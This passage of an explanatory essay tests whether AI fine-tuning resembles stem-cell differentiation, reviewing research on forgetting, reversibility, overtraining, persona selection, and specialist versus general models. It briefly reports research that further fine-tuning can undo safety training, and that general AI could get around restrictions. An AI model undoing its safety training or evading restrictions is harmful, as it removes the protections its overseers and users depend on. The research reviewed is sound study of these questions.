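If the two tasks mostly need opposite changes to the weights, the sum is negative, *A* rises and the model gets worse at the old task, which resembles differentiation. If the tasks depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero and the model keeps its old ability. If they need the same changes, *A* falls and the model gets better at the old task without training on it. Differentiation has no equivalent of this third case, because a cell does not become a better liver cell by turning into a neuron. Which case is most common depends on the tasks and the data, and can only be determined by experiment.

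The second prediction is that specialisation is hard to undo. Cells stay specialised because they pass on their epigenetic marks when they divide, and reprogramming has to overcome this. An ordinary neural network has no mechanism that restores its weights to their specialised values, and the training method that set those values can change them again.

A model could also be hard to restore because fine-tuning destroyed information. Marks on DNA leave the underlying genes intact, but changing a weight erases its old value. Comparing the model to software would therefore lead to the same prediction if fine-tuning overwrote the old abilities, but not if it only stopped the model from using them. Retraining can distinguish these cases. If the model recovers an ability after a few examples, it had probably kept most of it; if it needs nearly as much training as the first time, it had probably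 lost it. The test has to start from the fine-tuned weights alone, and it matters most to outsiders who have no copy of the base model.

The third prediction is that specialising gets harder the more training a system has already had. Each stage of differentiation leaves a cell fewer options for the next, and Briggs and King's failure with nuclei from more differentiated frog cells is consistent with this. The prediction would hold for software if longer pretraining made weights harder to change usefully, or made each change more damaging.

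More pretraining could also make a new task easier to learn, because a network that has read more text usually has more knowledge to build on, just as someone who knows Spanish will learn Italian faster than someone who knows only English. Cells have no counterpart to this. A model could show both effects, with more pretraining helping up to some point and hindering after it, and the analogy can't be used to predict where that point would be.

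### Why cheap copying changes the argument

The fourth prediction is that specialists work better than unspecialised systems. Cells have a physical reason to specialise. A muscle cell is full of contracting fibres, a red blood cell is full of oxygen-carrying protein, and no cell has room to be full of both. A body that needs to move and breathe therefore needs different cells, each committed to one type.

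A model's weights are information, and the same weights can do different jobs in different places at the same time. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A company could give two identical copies different roles, as in Banu's scheme, and swap them the next day without either copy losing any abilities. Running the copies takes expensive chips and electricity, but making them costs very little. A stem cell also copies itself, but its copies are unspecialised like the original, and each has to differentiate before it can do specialised work.

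The body's reason for having specialized cells therefore doesn't give a developer a reason to build specialized models. Losing range also has different consequences, because even severe narrowing affects only one copy, and the developer still has the base model. So fine-tuning could narrow a model without leaving the company with fewer abilities. People who argue from stem cells often assume that narrowing the model means the company loses abilities, because in a cell there is only one thing to be narrowed.

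Specialists might still work better because a network with few weights may lack the capacity to do everything well, and because tasks may interfere with one another when it learns them together, as He and Choi proposed for attention heads. If so, a specialist should beat a general model of the same size at the specialist's own task, and the advantage should shrink as the models get larger. A fair comparison needs a general model trained to follow instructions, because a base model that answers a question with more questions will lose to almost any specialist.

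### Why cells become cancers and files do not

The fifth prediction, that unspecialised systems are more dangerous, was Miller's main point, and it uses his mapping of general and narrow AI.

Cancer is possible because cells multiply and differ from one another. When a mutation lets a cell divide faster, that cell leaves more descendants, which inherit the mutation and may acquire others. The body has to restrain this competition throughout life. Pluripotent cells already multiply without limit, so they have one fewer restraint to escape before becoming cancerous.

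A stored model does not divide as a cell does, and the number of copies normally depends on the people who run it. Gradient descent keeps changes that lower the loss, whether or not they would lead to more copies. For software to share the cause of cancer, its copies would have to differ, pass on their differences, and become more or less numerous because of what they did. A program that changed as it spread from computer to computer would meet these conditions, but it would not need to be general. Computer viruses spread very well with almost no other abilities, so in software the capacity to multiply does not go with generality as it does in cells.

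General AI could be more dangerous than narrow AI for a different reason, such as being able to do more kinds of harm or get around restrictions that would stop a narrow system. Evidence for such claims has to come from studying AI. A test would need to compare general and narrow systems that are about equally good at the same job and have access to the same tools. Otherwise it might only show that more capable systems, or systems with more access, do more damage.

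All five predictions are now stated so that they can fail. Whoever runs the tests should decide beforehand how large a difference counts, because once the results are in, it is easy to call a small drop "narrowing" or a large one "mostly intact".

| Prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialising narrows a system | Scores on many unrelated tasks, before and after fine-tuning | Scores stay level or rise |
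| Specialising is hard to undo | Retraining needed to restore an old ability from the fine-tuned weights alone, compared with the training that first produced it | A small fraction of the original training is enough |
| Specialising gets harder with more training | Scores on a new task after identical fine-tuning of copies saved early and late in pretraining | Late copies do as well as early ones, or better |
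| Specialists work better | Scores of a specialist and a general model of the same size on the specialist's own task | The general model matches or beats the specialist |
| Unspecialised systems are more dangerous | Harmful actions by general and narrow systems with equal skill at a job and the same tools | Narrow systems do as much harm, or more |

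## Does fine-tuning act like cell differentiation?

Three of the five predictions are about fine-tuning: that it narrows a model, is hard to undo, and works less well after longer pretraining. Most of the people who ran the relevant experiments were not thinking about cells, but He and Choi were, so their work on attention heads comes first.

### Five tasks and 144 attention heads

For each word in a sentence, an attention head computes proportions that add up to one and mixes in information from the other words in those proportions. In "The dog that chased the cats was hungry", one head might link "was" to "dog" while another links "chased" to "cats". The version of BERT in He and Choi's main experiments has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

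He and Choi (2021), in *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, hoped to save computation by using one fine-tuned copy of BERT to analyse a sentence in five ways, which would normally take five copies. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names and similar expressions, linking each word to the word it depends on, dividing the sentence into nested phrases, and working out who did what to whom. He and Choi fine-tuned one copy per task, then a single copy on all five tasks together, with a separate output component for each. They trained every version three times with different random seeds.

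| Task | Separate copies | One shared copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 98.32 ± 0.02 | 98.25 ± 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Names | 89.04 ± 0.14 | 88.94 ± 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Word dependencies (parsing) | 94.24 ± 0.03 | 93.84 ± 0.08 | −0.40 |
| Nested phrases | 94.43 ± 0.03 | 94.10 ± 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Who did what to whom (role labelling) | 82.93 ± 0.08 | 82.30 ± 0.13 | −0.63 |

The scores are out of 100, and the figure after each ± is the standard deviation over the three runs. The shared copy did worse on every task. He and Choi then tried all ten pairs of tasks and found that sometimes one task improved, but never both. For example, training on names and word dependencies together raised the names score from 89.04 to 89.43 but lowered the dependencies score to 94.06.

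To find out why sharing hurt, they pruned the network, which means removing parts of it to see what it can do without. They gave every head a switch:

output of head *j* = *z*ⱼ × (its usual output)

A *z* of 1 leaves the head alone and a *z* of 0 removes it. Gradient descent cannot adjust a switch with only two positions, so *z* could take values in between, and the loss included a penalty for every head that stayed on. The single-task models kept between 41 and 53 per cent of their heads, with scores close to those of the full network. They also kept mostly the same heads, many of them in the middle layers. The correlation in head use between any two tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

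He and Choi took this overlap as evidence for their stem cell hypothesis, which holds that such heads can become expert at any one task but not at several very different ones at once. They also tested how well individual heads recognised particular kinds of word. For singular common nouns, the best heads scored 44 per cent before fine-tuning, 91 per cent after fine-tuning on parts of speech alone, and only 55 per cent after training on all five tasks.

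The shared model as a whole still labelled 98.25 per cent of words correctly, so the rest of the network made up for nearly all of the expertise its individual heads had lost.

The other differences are small too. The gap for names is no larger than the variation between runs, and there were only three runs. The gap for role labelling is more convincing, but it shrank from 0.63 to 0.16 when He and Choi pruned the shared copy to about half its heads. If the tasks had been competing for too few heads, removing half of them should not have helped, unless pruning improved the training in some other way.

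He and Choi saw similar patterns in three other models of the period, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. All are old and small by present standards. A larger model has more heads to divide among tasks, so interference might well be weaker in it, but these experiments can't show whether it is.

The comparison with stem cells also leaves out self-renewal. Because stem cells copy themselves, the body never needs one cell to be a neuron and a blood cell at once. An attention head has a fixed place in the network and cannot copy itself, so conflict arises when training on five tasks changes the same head. A developer can avoid this by copying all of BERT five times, as He and Choi did for their separate models. Their experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost by sharing one model instead of using five, which was less than one point on every task.

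### What a fine-tuned model loses

Joint training shows whether tasks interfere with each other, but the first prediction is about how training on something new affects a model's old abilities. Researchers have known for decades that neural networks trained on one task after another tend to get worse at the earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used published copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, saved at many points during pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions or, in another experiment, to answer questions about pictures. They then tested them on ten benchmarks mostly unrelated to the fine-tuning, such as school science questions and puzzles about everyday physical objects. Fine-tuning on pictures made the model worse at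 several of these text benchmarks, and the loss was greater in copies with longer pretraining.

They also trained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, so that they could control every stage. They measured forgetting by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. After fine-tuning on mathematics, code or general questions, the models had higher perplexity on ordinary web text. The larger the steps that gradient descent took during fine-tuning, the more the perplexity rose.

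The amount of narrowing therefore depends a good deal on the developer's choices. Smaller training steps preserve more of the old abilities, and so does a penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values. Developers also commonly mix examples of the old tasks into the new training data. Each method has drawbacks, and Springer and colleagues found that steps small enough to protect general ability sometimes left the model worse at the new task. Still, a developer can give up some performance on the new task to keep more general ability, whereas a cell cannot keep part of its ability to become blood by becoming a slightly worse neuron.

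Benchmarks taken before and after fine-tuning can show that a model no longer does something, but not whether it is still able to. This limitation matters for the second prediction.

### Abilities that come back

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues built small networks in which they could look for the missing ability directly. In their main experiment, they pretrained a network to count how often the letters a, b or c occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some versions, every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more b than a's, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

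Networks that had seldom practised counting b's in pretraining learned this shortcut. They still counted a's internally, because the shortcut depended on it, but they now gave wrong answers when asked for the number of a's, so a benchmark would have recorded the ability as lost. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper". When fine-tuning had used small weight updates, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the performance on the old task, while performance on the new task fell.

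They also measured how much retraining was needed to restore the old ability. After 10,000 steps of training on b's, they trained the networks to count a's again. Networks that had practised b's often in pretraining, and had less need of the shortcut, recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had practised b's very little took about 3,000. A comparison network that had never learned to count a's took about 4,500, and succeeded only with the larger of two step sizes. Recovery therefore took a small fraction of the original effort in the best cases and about two-thirds of it in the worst.

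In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write short stories for children and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. The most effective method left twists in 12 per cent of stories, the same share as in a control model pretrained without twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the model pretrained with twists put them in 56 per cent of its stories and the control in 31 per cent, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. These percentages are rough. Under another method, the share fell from 88 per cent to 50 and rose again to 75 as training continued, which suggests that the samples were small.

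Jain and colleagues fine-tuned tiny models with steps 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining. Larger steps sometimes changed the underlying computation as well. Their results show that an ability can survive fine-tuning even when it seems to be gone, but it may not survive heavy retraining.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, looked for something similar in ordinary language models with up to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on a dataset in three stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies to imitate the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier copies to imitate later ones (forward). Training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons. For one Llama 2 model the losses were 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, but in another comparison they were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions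 also used different target text, so part of the gap could come from one set of answers being easier to predict.

In a further experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. With more positive training, the models' reviews became negative faster and ended up more negative. The change then slowed, which they interpret as the models getting close to their pretrained behaviour and resisting further change. They found the same pattern when they trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with longer pretraining.

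Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end. If the same force pulls on all of them, the stiff ones stretch less, and in their theory a large dataset acts like a stiff spring:

*F* ∝ |*D*| × Δ

|*D*| is the size of a dataset, Δ is how far the model moves away from that dataset when further training disturbs it, and *F* is the same for every dataset. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, a disturbance will move the model a thousand times further from the fine-tuning data than from the pretraining data.

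The derivation treats the datasets as though the model had learned them all together, but in practice fine-tuning comes last, and catastrophic forgetting suggests that the latest training has more influence than its share of the data would imply. The review experiment is also flawed, because training on negative reviews would move a model away from positive ones whether or not it had any tendency to revert. The direction of the result is more believable than the law. A little further training can undo fine-tuning, and a large pretrained model's specialised behaviour is less stable than a cell's type. If Ji and colleagues are right, the base model is at the bottom of the valley, where Waddington's picture puts the specialised cell, and fine-tuning pushes the model partway up the side.

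Some fine-tuning methods make reversal trivial. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights *W*, the model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin tables that multiply to give one of the same size as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With *B* only 8 columns wide and *A* only 8 rows deep, the two contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4 per cent as many. Taking *BA* away restores the original model exactly, and a company can keep one base model and swap in a different small addition for each customer.

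LoRA does not prevent narrowing, because the model may still do worse at old tasks while the addition is in place. Someone who receives only *W*′, with the two parts already added together, can't tell which part to subtract and, as with ordinary fine-tuning, has to hope that retraining works.

### When more pretraining hurts

Springer and colleagues also tested the third prediction, about longer pretraining, on OLMo-1B. The model's scores before fine-tuning kept rising up to 3 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads).

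Fine-tuning the copies to follow instructions changed their ranking. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse on a test of instruction-following than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many. When the model was fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures, extra pretraining still improved its performance on the pictures and lowered its scores only on some text benchmarks.

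These copies all came from a single training run, so the shrinking step size during that run could have caused the effect. Springer and colleagues ruled this out in their smaller models by completing a separate run for each length of pretraining. They also added random noise to the finished weights without fine-tuning, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, more pretraining still improved the noisy models, because the base model's improvement outweighed its growing fragility. After some point, more pretraining made the noisy models worse.

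They explain the effect with a much simpler network that learns features of the data one at a time, strongest first. Call the strength of a feature in the pretraining data *s*, and the strength that the fine-tuning task needs *f*. Learning the feature lowers the pretraining loss by about *s*². Fine-tuning then moves its strength from *s* to *f*, which raises the pretraining loss by about (*f* − *s*)². The overall effect of having learned it is

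change in final loss ≈ (*f* − *s*)² − *s*²

which is positive when *f* is more than twice *s*. With *s* = 1 and *f* = 3, the network gains 1 in pretraining and loses 4 in fine-tuning. If it had stopped before learning the feature, fine-tuning would have had nothing to distort, because in this setting a feature that starts at zero stays there.

In language models, the outcome also depends on the size of the fine-tuning steps. Springer and colleagues chose the best step size for each new task, which prevented the damage in some cases but not all. On two of six tasks in the small models, even performance on the new task eventually got worse with longer pretraining.

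The effect did not appear in models with 7 billion weights and up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That may only be because the larger models had not been trained on enough tokens. In OLMo-1B, the effect began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. If the effect depends on this ratio, which nobody has shown, it would begin at 17.5 trillion tokens in a model with 7 billion weights. That amount is plausible, since the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion.

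The stem cell analogy predicted that models trained for longer would be harder to specialise, and some are, but for nearly the opposite reason. A cell becomes more stable as it differentiates, and signals that would once have changed its type stop having any effect, whereas an overtrained model becomes less stable and is damaged by changes it would once have tolerated. Someone who relied on the analogy would expect the weights to resist fine-tuning and would probably use larger steps, which make the damage worse.

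Networks can also lose the capacity to learn, which is closer to what happens in cells. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training pictures. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores would mean the networks were learning less well. The networks got up to 88 per cent correct on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

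In another experiment, they taught a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while it continued to practise the old ones. At first, the earlier training helped the network do better than one trained from scratch on the same objects. The advantage disappeared after about 40 kinds, and by 100 the network was 5 per cent less accurate than the fresh one. They also trained a simulated ant to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

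Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost anything, others had become near-duplicates, and in the ant's case the weights had steadily grown. Dohare and colleagues prevented most of this with continual backpropagation, which gives new random starting values to the units that contribute least. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, this method replaced about one unit per layer every 200 updates, and the network lost no plasticity. Penalising large weights also helped a great deal in several of the experiments. Reprogramming a cell erases its specialised identity to restore its ability to become other cell types, whereas these networks regained their ability to learn and kept what they had learned.

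Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because repeating so many long training runs would have cost too much. They also note that plasticity may not decline over a few tasks. A typical language model goes through one long pretraining on mixed data and then a few rounds of fine-tuning, not 2,000 unrelated tasks in sequence. Their results matter more for a system that would have to keep learning for as long as it is in use.

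### Choosing a character instead of becoming a cell type

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offer a different account of what further training does. They argue that a base model learns to write as a huge range of characters because it has to predict text by and about real people, fictional people and imaginary robots. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant that users talk to.

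In its strictest form, this account treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence, and each training example counts in favour of the characters who would be likely to write it:

P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character)

Suppose a base model gives 90 per cent probability to a plain-spoken character and 10 per cent to a pirate. Fine-tuning on one example that the pirate is five times as likely to write would raise the pirate's share to 0.5 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 36 per cent. The plain-spoken character becomes less likely but remains available, and a few examples that favour it would restore its share. On this account, fine-tuning should be easy to undo, and should narrow what a model usually does without removing much of what it can do.

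Features that researchers identify inside a base model usually mean the same thing after further training, which fits the analogy. But when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model would, and wrote no poem. A liver cell, by contrast, does not go back to behaving like a pluripotent cell when moved to a different part of the body.

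Other observations show that fine-tuning changes what a model writes outside the assistant's turns. In one test, a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will ask the assistant an easy probability question, and if it lands tails, the user will ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops before the result, and the model has to continue the user's turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of their account is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

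They are also unsure how much further training can add. They cite Guo and colleagues, who found that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. But Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. If developers keep expanding this stage of training, the share of behaviour that comes from characters in the pretraining data may shrink.

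The persona account explains reversal better than the stem cell analogy does, but it doesn't explain everything that Springer and colleagues measured. Switching to another character should not make a model worse at everyday physics, unless that character knows less physics. The persona account also gives no obvious reason why longer pretraining should make a model more fragile. Damage to the weights explains both results more simply.

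The persona account also has more in common with cell biology than its rivalry with the stem cell analogy suggests. Selecting one character from many, or putting a wrapper around an ability that still works, resembles turning some genes on and leaving others off. But the models have no equivalent of the epigenetic marks that keep a cell's selection in place.

### How the three predictions fare

Fine-tuning does tend to narrow a model, so the first prediction is right about the direction. It doesn't specify the size of the loss, which can be anything from a fraction of a point to serious, and it misses the cases in which one task helps another. A company that plans to fine-tune a model should expect some losses on unrelated tasks and test for them, but it has no reason to expect the model to lose nearly all its options, as a cell does.

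The second prediction is mostly wrong. A developer who has kept the base model or used LoRA can undo fine-tuning immediately, and even someone with only the fine-tuned weights can often recover an old ability with much less training than it first took. The exceptions are likely to involve large steps or long retraining. This makes models easier to reuse. But Miller found it reassuring that specialised cells stay specialised, and fine-tuning a general model to be narrow or harmless doesn't provide that assurance, because someone else can fine-tune it back.

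Whether more training makes a model harder to specialise depends on the model and the training. The evidence supports this third prediction for a model with a billion weights and very long pretraining, and for small networks that learn thousands of tasks in sequence. There is not yet such evidence for larger language models, and in the networks that lost plasticity, fairly simple changes to the training method prevented most of the loss. A forecast that general AI will become unable to learn new work would need evidence from large models that continue to learn after release, which neither cells nor these experiments provide.

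## Are specialised systems better and safer than general ones?

Someone who takes the body as a guide would expect companies to rely mostly on specialised AI systems, each better at its job than a general model and less likely to do harm. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar view without using the analogy with cells.

### The forecast of many narrow services

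In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services. One service might translate, another drive cars, and others develop new services. On this view, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection, and no single system needs all the abilities. Drexler compared the services to tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a request that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a service that can make a new tile.

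His reasons came from how people learn and work. Organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering have little to do with one another, so different people can learn them at the same time, and nobody would gain much by merging the jobs. He expected machine learning to follow the same pattern, and wrote of the AI systems of his day, "Generality is a challenge, not a default." He also cited a translation network that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017 from thousands of small networks called experts. A managing component picked several experts to process each fragment of a sentence. The researchers did not assign the experts specialities, but during training they came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning.

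Drexler distrusted biological assumptions about AI. He pointed out that a new copy of an AI system starts with a download rather than going through birth and development as an organism does, and that software can pass on knowledge by copying the weights instead of by teaching and imitation.

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. He mentioned fine-tuning a network that already performed a similar task, but he did not foresee that developers could start from one pretrained model for nearly every task, which became the usual way of building AI services.

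The difference is mainly one of cost. Suppose that training a system from scratch for one task costs *C*, that a shared base model costs *F*, and that adapting the base model to one task costs *a*. For *n* tasks, separate systems cost *n* × *C* and adapted ones cost *F* + *n* × *a*, so sharing is cheaper when

*n* > *F* / (*C* − *a*)

If building a system from scratch costs $10 million, training a base model costs $100 million and adapting it to each task costs $100,000, sharing the base model is cheaper once there are at least eleven tasks. For a thousand tasks, it costs $200 million, compared with $10 billion for building every system from scratch.

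Sharing a base model across tasks also affects how fast automation could spread. If every task needed its own training, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and the rest over many years. If most of the cost goes into the base model, companies may have little to sell until it is good enough, and then many tasks become cheap to automate at about the same time. How sudden this is depends on how quickly base models improve.

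Drexler was right to expect many AI services, but a large share of them are now derived from a few general models. In that respect, the industry looks more like the stem cell picture, in which unspecialised cells give rise to specialised ones, than like his tiles. This does not show whether the specialised systems work better than the general models they came from.

### General models that overtook specialists

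In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights trained on a mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) describes it as significantly better than earlier models at financial tasks. But GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI released in the same month, scored about 76 per cent on a set of multi-step arithmetic questions about company reports, while BloombergGPT scored about 43 per cent.

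GPT-4 was probably much larger than BloombergGPT, though OpenAI has never published its size. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a specialist beats a general model of the same size. It does show that a company can spend a lot on a specialist and find that a general model already outperforms it.

The same thing happened in programming contests, where there is enough detail to separate the benefit of specialising from that of a better general model. OpenAI's o1 is a general model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares it with o3, the general model that succeeded it, and with o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

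OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, with a focus on hard programming problems. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, along with test inputs to try them on. The procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants had.

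OpenAI rated the systems on simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that ranks competitive programmers:

| System | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra training on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| The same, with the full selection procedure (o1-ioi) | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

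The first four rows come close to the fair test of the fourth prediction, because they all start from the same model. Specialising added 541 points, 134 from the extra training and 407 from the hand-designed selection procedure. Then o3 beat the specialised model by 510 points without that procedure.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 with 50 submissions per problem, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have earned about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI chose these from about a thousand programs per problem, simply by taking those on which the model had done the most computation. o3 had also learned to check its work on some problems by writing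 a slow but simple program and comparing the results with those of its faster one, which was part of the strategy that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

OpenAI had also given o3 much more reinforcement learning than o1, so o3 did not win just by being general. But the result still matters to anyone deciding whether to specialise a model, because the specialist did better than the general model it came from but worse than the next general model.

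Mathematics followed a similar course. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days. In 2025 a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini read the problems in ordinary English and scored 35, enough for gold, within the contest's time limit. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. However, DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, so it was a general model with some specialisation.

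Developers still specialise models for contests. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 informatics olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits them in rotation, much like the procedure that o3 had done without. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes how a model was specialised more thoroughly, using selected problems, artificial examples of reasoning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This training improved the model's score with a single submission, and a procedure for refining its answers brought it to gold-medal level with 50 submissions. Specialising still seems useful to people who can't use,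 or don't want to pay for, the best general model.

### Where specialists keep their lead

General models have not replaced AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that von Wendt admired. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the standard example of what concentrating on one task can achieve. DeepMind designed both the network and its training around protein structure. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and co-author of that paper, told James Manyika of Google in an interview that the protein models that work well are "really specialized". He hopes for more generic ones in future (*Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

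DeepMind's GraphCast, a specialised weather forecasting model, learned from about four decades of weather records. In 2023 its developers reported that it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures they compared. It has fewer than 40 million weights, far fewer than a large language model. The conventional forecast came from a physical simulation, so the result shows that a specialised system can be excellent, but not that a general AI model would do worse with the same data.

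Dedicated chess programs have been better than any person for decades, and LeCun likes to point out that a $30 gadget can beat most of us. Language models can play too, but there is no sign that any of them can match the best chess programs without using a chess program itself. A general method can also produce specialists. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018, used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each.

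Goldfeder and colleagues make a related distinction between developers' expertise and a model's specialisation. They accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. They argue that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein model, but that the model will still benefit from working only on proteins.

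Small models also have an advantage in routine work because they need less computation. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment it produces, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about a twenty-fifth of the computation of one with 175 billion. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need a large model's knowledge of unrelated subjects such as history. If fine-tuning a small model costs $50,000 and saves a tenth of a cent per invoice, it recovers its cost after 50 million invoices, which is a plausible number for a large bank but not for a dentist.

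A general agent can run a chess program or a weather model as a tool, just as a doctor sends a blood sample to a laboratory, so many users never have to choose between general and specialised systems. Drexler expected broad systems to coordinate narrower ones. That forecast has held up better than his expectation that trying to make one system cover the full range of human knowledge would bring diminishing returns.

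### Why sharing helps some tasks and not others

Goldfeder and colleagues go further than these examples and argue that specialised systems should outperform general ones in principle. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. For example, suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every string is equally likely. Whatever rule the program follows, it will be right half the time on average. To do better, its rule must rely on an assumption about the strings, which will be wrong for some of them.

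However, the theorem covers all possible problems, and most of those have no pattern that anyone would want a machine to find. The tasks that people pay for have a lot in common. Contracts, medical notes and computer programs all refer to the same world, and many of them are in English. A model can make assumptions that suit all these tasks and still be bad at tasks nobody needs done, such as predicting random digits.

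Their other argument is that a system with a fixed amount of energy will do better if it spends it on a few tasks than if it spreads it over many. With infinitely many tasks, each would get almost nothing. This would be right if effort on one task never helped with another and if a general model had no more to spend than a specialist. In practice, a company can put the money from thousands of uses into one model. Suppose there are *n* tasks, each with enough customers to pay for an amount of training *E*, and that a fraction *s* of the training on any task also helps with every other. As a rough approximation, the useful training for each task in a shared model is

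*E* + *s* × (*n* − 1) × *E*

A specialist gets only *E*. With 100 tasks and *s* = 0.1, the shared model gets 10.9 times as much. If *s* is negative, because the tasks interfere, the specialist gets more. Goldfeder and colleagues call this negative transfer, and the attention-head experiments by He and Choi found a mild case of it. In practice, *s* varies between pairs of tasks. It is probably high for contract law and tax advice, and close to zero for contract law and protein folding.

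This would explain much of the pattern. General models overtook specialised ones in finance, programming and mathematics, where reasoning in text carries over from one field to another. Specialised models have kept their lead where the important data are unlike text, such as air pressure readings or protein sequences, or where speed and price matter more than small gains in quality. But this explanation came after the fact, and a general model trained on enough weather data might yet disprove it.

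Bodies divide labour under different conditions from software. A liver cell gains nothing from a neuron's experience, and the body cannot copy the neuron's connections into the liver. A person needs years to learn a second profession, which is why Drexler thought that people have to learn in parallel. Software can be copied, which removes this pressure to specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite ecologists' finding that a species able to live in several environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them, and think that competition will likewise eliminate AI systems that are too expensive or inaccurate for a particular job. Competition on price favours small specialists, but it also favours spreading the cost of one large model over many customers.

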